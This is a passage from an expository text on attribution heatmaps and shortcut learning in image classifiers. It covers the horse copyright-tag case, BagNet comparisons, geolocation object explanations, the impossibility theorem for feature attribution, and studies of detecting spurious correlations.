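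Removing the tag shows that the classifier needed it in that photograph, and pasting it shows that it can produce the label where there is no horse. The tag may not do so in every picture. Horses often stand on grass, so the meadow could already have brought the car close to the threshold.

Four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, so the classifier must also use something else. To find out what, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of all horse photographs with a method they call spectral relevance analysis. The program shrinks the maps to a common size and links each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it. Let $W$ be the table of links, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, and let $D$ be the diagonal table with each map's number of links. The matrix

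$$L=D-W$$

has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of maps that has no links to the rest. In real data a few links usually connect the groups, so the program looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump. For horses, it found four groups. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other parts of a riding tournament, and in the remaining two on the tag, once in upright and once in wide photographs. The edits confirm the role of the tag. Confirming the role of hurdles in the same way would require pasting a hurdle into a picture without a horse.

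A simpler summary would not have revealed the tag. Bach and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the box around the object by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, this ratio was 1.08 for boats but only 0.40 for horses, and seven of the 20 classes had a higher ratio than horses. A tag covers few pixels, so even very strong relevance there raises the average outside the box only slightly.

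### Water, sky and padding

The ratio was high for boats because the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay mostly on the water in the lower part of the picture. In some photographs the boats received negative relevance, apparently because they covered the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested both classifiers on an image of a shipwreck on land. In the Fisher vector classifier, the image counted strongly against "boat" and the prediction was "aeroplane", while in the deep network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat". This result supports the map, but less firmly than the edits support the finding about the tag, because a wreck on land differs from a floating boat in more than the missing water.

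The deep network had a shortcut of its own. It accepts only square pictures, so the group padded each photograph to a square by repeating its border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding is usually plain blue. Nobody noticed anything unusual when inspecting the heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye, but the grouping method found a set of aeroplane pictures in which the relevance lay on the padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The network had looked sound in the comparison of horse photographs, which did not reveal this shortcut.

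Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied more on context. First, it computes separate features for eight areas of the picture, so it can easily learn that something in the bottom left matters. Second, the deep network had already learned ImageNet's classes "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it had features for the animal itself. Both reasons are plausible. One could test them by training the Fisher vector classifier without the separate areas and the network without ImageNet.

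### What BagNets imply about ordinary networks

A regional map would show most of what determines a network's score if that score were close to a sum of evidence from small patches. BagNets compute such a sum by design, and Brendel and Bethge examined how closely ordinary networks resemble them. VGG-16's class scores correlated with those of BagNet-9 at 0.70, BagNet-17 at 0.79 and BagNet-33 at 0.88. Brendel and Bethge call this only a first hint. Two networks that label most photographs correctly will have similar scores even if they use different features.

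A more direct test is to scramble the picture. A BagNet's score stays the same if the patches change places, so a network that works like a BagNet should cope with a picture whose parts are in the wrong order. Cutting a photograph into pieces would create new edges, so Brendel and Bethge used an algorithm that paints a new picture with the same texture. If $A_{k,p}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$ in a hidden layer, the algorithm matches the sums

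$$G_{kl}=\sum_p A_{k,p}\,A_{l,p}$$

for all pairs of feature maps. These sums record which features occur together at the same position, but not where. The result looks like a jumble of fur, eyes and grass, and people often can't recognise the object. VGG-16 still reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.4 percent, compared with 90.1 percent on the original photographs.

The test favours VGG-16, because the algorithm takes its feature maps from a network of the same family and so preserves what such a network responds to. The algorithm doesn't work with ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons that are not fully clear, so the result provides little information about them.

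This finding is compatible with the experiment by Burgert and colleagues in which a ResNet-50 kept only 28 percent of its accuracy after they shuffled the pieces of a 6-by-6 grid. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2 percent of all possible 33-pixel patches lie completely inside one piece. The shuffling therefore destroys nearly all the patches that BagNet-33 uses, and a network that relied only on local evidence would also lose accuracy.

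Brendel and Bethge also divided photographs into square patches and masked every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one patch at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate changes in the score add up to the joint change, provided the masked patches are far enough apart. For each ordinary network, they measured the correlation between the sum of the separate changes and the joint change. In VGG-16, patches more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

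This measure can miss interactions. If the joint change were always half the sum of the separate changes, the correlation would be perfect even though the patches interacted strongly.

Their last comparison used BagNet heatmaps to decide which parts of a photograph to hide from another network. They masked the 100 highest-ranked patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13 percent of the picture, and recorded the average probability of the class that had been in the lead. A lower value means that the map found more of what the network needed:

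| Network | Integrated gradients | Best of four attribution methods | BagNet-17 heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

The BagNet map did better than the attribution methods in every row, even though it came from a different model and they had full access to the network under test. The places that matter to a BagNet therefore matter to the other networks too. This doesn't show whether the networks use the same features in those places, since one network could use the fur on a cat's face and another the arrangement of the eyes. The result also shows a weakness of deletion tests, because a map can easily pass one without explaining the network at all.

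VGG-16 lost more confidence than the deeper networks when image patches were removed. Brendel and Bethge take this as another sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. Treating a score as a sum of local evidence is therefore a fair approximation for VGG-16 but a worse one for ResNet-152.

All of these networks are convolutional, and the results may not carry over to vision transformers, whose tokens mix information from the whole image. The masking test needs only the class scores, so it would work on a transformer without changes.

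### Objects that reveal a country

In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested whether highlighted regions carry information in a task where people know many of the clues. Players of the game GeoGuessr guess where a street is from road markings, plants or buildings. Durrieu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on about 100,000 street photographs to tell France, India and Japan apart, and it reached 87 percent accuracy.

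They computed heatmaps for 600 other photographs with Grad-CAM and three further methods, and kept the brightest pixels. A segmentation model then outlined objects in these areas. Each object's score combined its overlap with the bright area, its average brightness on the map and the brightness at its centre. The program drew a slightly enlarged box around each of the highest-scoring objects. It hid the boxes in a deletion test and everything else in an insertion test. As a control, it repeated both tests with ten sets of random boxes of similar size and coverage.

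In every configuration, hiding the chosen boxes lowered the accuracy more than hiding random ones, and showing only the chosen boxes preserved more of it. The boxes contained vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, among other things. These interventions on hundreds of photographs confirm that the highlighted places carry more information than average.

Boxes around any objects, chosen without a heatmap, might also have beaten the random boxes, which often land on sky or bare road where there may be little to see. A fairer control would use boxes around objects of the same size that the heatmap ranked low. Durrieu and colleagues acknowledge that they need further baselines. Their comparison of segmentation models also doesn't separate the effect of where the boxes are placed from the effect of how much of the picture they cover. SAM2 did poorly on deletion, which they attribute to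 the small number of objects it outlined, so its boxes covered less of the picture.

The experiment also doesn't show what the network used inside a box. A box around a road sign contains the sign's colour, shape and script, along with a bit of the surroundings, and the accuracy depends on all of them together.

### What a regional map leaves out

In photographs of sheep, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the wool and the deep network's on the border of the animal. Bach and colleagues conclude that the network recognises sheep by their shape, and they credit its higher accuracy to this. But the border also contains curls of wool and a contrast between light wool and darker grass, and a network that used either could produce the same map. Filling the sheep's outline with another texture, or cutting a different outline from a picture of wool, could help separate these possibilities.

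Attributions computed by hiding parts of an image can miss whether a classifier depends on how those parts are arranged. Suppose classifier A gives "cat" 1 point for each eye and 1 for the nose, wherever they are, while classifier B gives 3 points if all three form a face and 0 otherwise. Both give a normal photograph a score of 3, and each part has a Shapley value of 1 in both. Moving the nose above the eyes leaves A's score at 3 but reduces B's to 0. Hiding one part at a time would distinguish A from B, because A's score falls to 2 and B's to 0. But it would not distinguish B from a classifier C that gives 3 points whenever all three parts are present, in any arrangement. Hiding parts doesn't move them, so B and C give the same score for every combination of hidden parts.

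An attribution map may not show which of several correlated regions the model relied on. In PASCAL photographs, chairs, sofas and dining tables often appear together, and the deep network used far more context for these classes than for others. The ratio of relevance outside the object to relevance inside it was 0.68 for chairs and 0.50 for dining tables, compared with 0.09 for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to the classes sharing photographs. If a map for "dining table" highlights the chairs, the network may have learned that chairs stand near tables, or it may have a feature for wooden legs that responds to both. How much relevance each region receives then depends partly on how the attribution method splits the shared evidence. Testing the network on pictures of a waiting room full of chairs and of a table without chairs would be more informative than making a second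 map of the same dining room.

An attribution map can make evidence that is spread over the whole picture hard to see. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists scanner properties among the shortcuts that medical classifiers use. Suppose that one scanner's grain raises the score for "fracture" by 5 points, spread evenly over 100 regions, and that a crack in the bone adds 2 points in one of them. The region with the crack receives 2.05 and every other region 0.05. The map shows a bright crack on an almost blank picture, although the grain accounts for 5 of the 7 points. Adding up the faint values would reveal the grain's contribution, provided the method satisfies completeness. Hiding one region at a time might reveal only the crack, since the other 99 regions would still have the grain.

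### An impossibility theorem

These limits concern particular kinds of evidence, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general one. Increasing a feature with a positive contribution won't necessarily raise the score, and a feature with a contribution of zero may still matter, although people often assume otherwise.

A single pixel is enough to see why. Let its brightness be 0.8, with a black baseline of 0, and consider three models whose scores depend only on this pixel and follow straight lines between the listed values:

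| Brightness | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the rising model | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Score of the falling model | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Score of the flat model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness alone determines the contribution, which is the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. This is 1 for all three models, even though making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first model's score, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. The contribution measures the total change in score as the pixel goes from black to 0.8, so it doesn't show how the score responds to a small change at 0.8.

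The theorem extends this to models with many features, for methods that are complete and linear. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the contribution it would have in its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

The feature must also be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range in question. A black baseline meets this second condition for any pixel that isn't nearly black. Finally, for any behaviour inside the range, the set of possible models must include models that show this behaviour and continue outside the range in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

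Now suppose a user wants to decide between two behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score, from the contributions alone. Call the lowest probability of detecting the second behaviour in any model that has it the sensitivity, and the lowest probability of not reporting it in any model that has the first behaviour the specificity. Then every decision rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

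A coin flip reaches this limit, with a value of 0.5 for both. The proof constructs one model for each behaviour, like the rising and falling models above, with the same contribution in both. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result from single features to groups of features, so it also applies to regions.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, which trained networks might avoid, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In the family of functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear contribution at $x=1$ disagrees with the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases, for baselines in which $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1. They also trained convolutional networks on images, treated each pixel as a feature and varied sampled pixels by up to 10 percent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing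 at predicting whether the output would rise and whether it would change a lot. So did plain gradients and two other local methods, although the theorem doesn't apply to them. This is a hard test because a single pixel barely affects such a network, and results for whole regions could be better.

The theorem does not contradict completeness. It also does not apply to methods that violate completeness, such as occlusion or Grad-CAM, but that is not evidence in their favour.

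Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether a score changes with a pixel's value, they set the pixel to 20 nearby values and recorded the outputs, without using any attribution. Removing the tag from a horse photograph is the same kind of test, but someone must first suspect that the tag matters. Attribution maps are still useful for suggesting which features to test.

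### Searching for unknown shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations detect shortcuts that a model has learned. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class as a shortcut.

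To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They used a network as a faulty example if more than 85 percent switched, and as a normal one if fewer than 10 percent did. They then judged the maps by whether they agreed with the results of this test.

They compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity. These are the results for pictures with a tag:

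| Method | Bone age, faulty network | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the faulty networks mark the tag. The normal networks do not use the tag, but their maps mark it almost as much. For dogs, the normal network's gradient map was closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. Part of this similarity may come from large dark areas that all the maps share. Still, a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that the network uses the tag, and the horse case would be much less convincing without the edited pictures.

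All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when Adebayo and colleagues knew what to look for. Like the scanner grain described above, blur has no outline and covers much of the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and sees only pictures without it. For each method, they compared the maps of a faulty and a normal network on such pictures. For bone age, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps don't alert the user. But the low values mean that the maps did differ, and it is unclear whether that difference is a warning sign without knowing how much the maps of two separately trained normal networks differ. They might differ just as much.

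In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some had been warned that there might be a shortcut. For the faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw an explanation that measures the influence of named concepts, including the shortcut.

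*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective at detecting the shortcut.

The horse tag, which nobody knew about until a heatmap highlighted it, doesn't necessarily contradict Adebayo and colleagues either. The group that found it was looking at photographs with the tag in them, while the simulated user never sees the shortcut. The chance of finding the tag this way therefore depends heavily on how often it occurs. If a fifth of the horse photographs have it, ten chosen at random have an 89 percent chance of including at least one with the tag. If only one photograph in a hundred has it, that chance falls to about 10 percent, and someone would have to look at roughly 230 maps to have a 90 percent chance of seeing the tag at least once.
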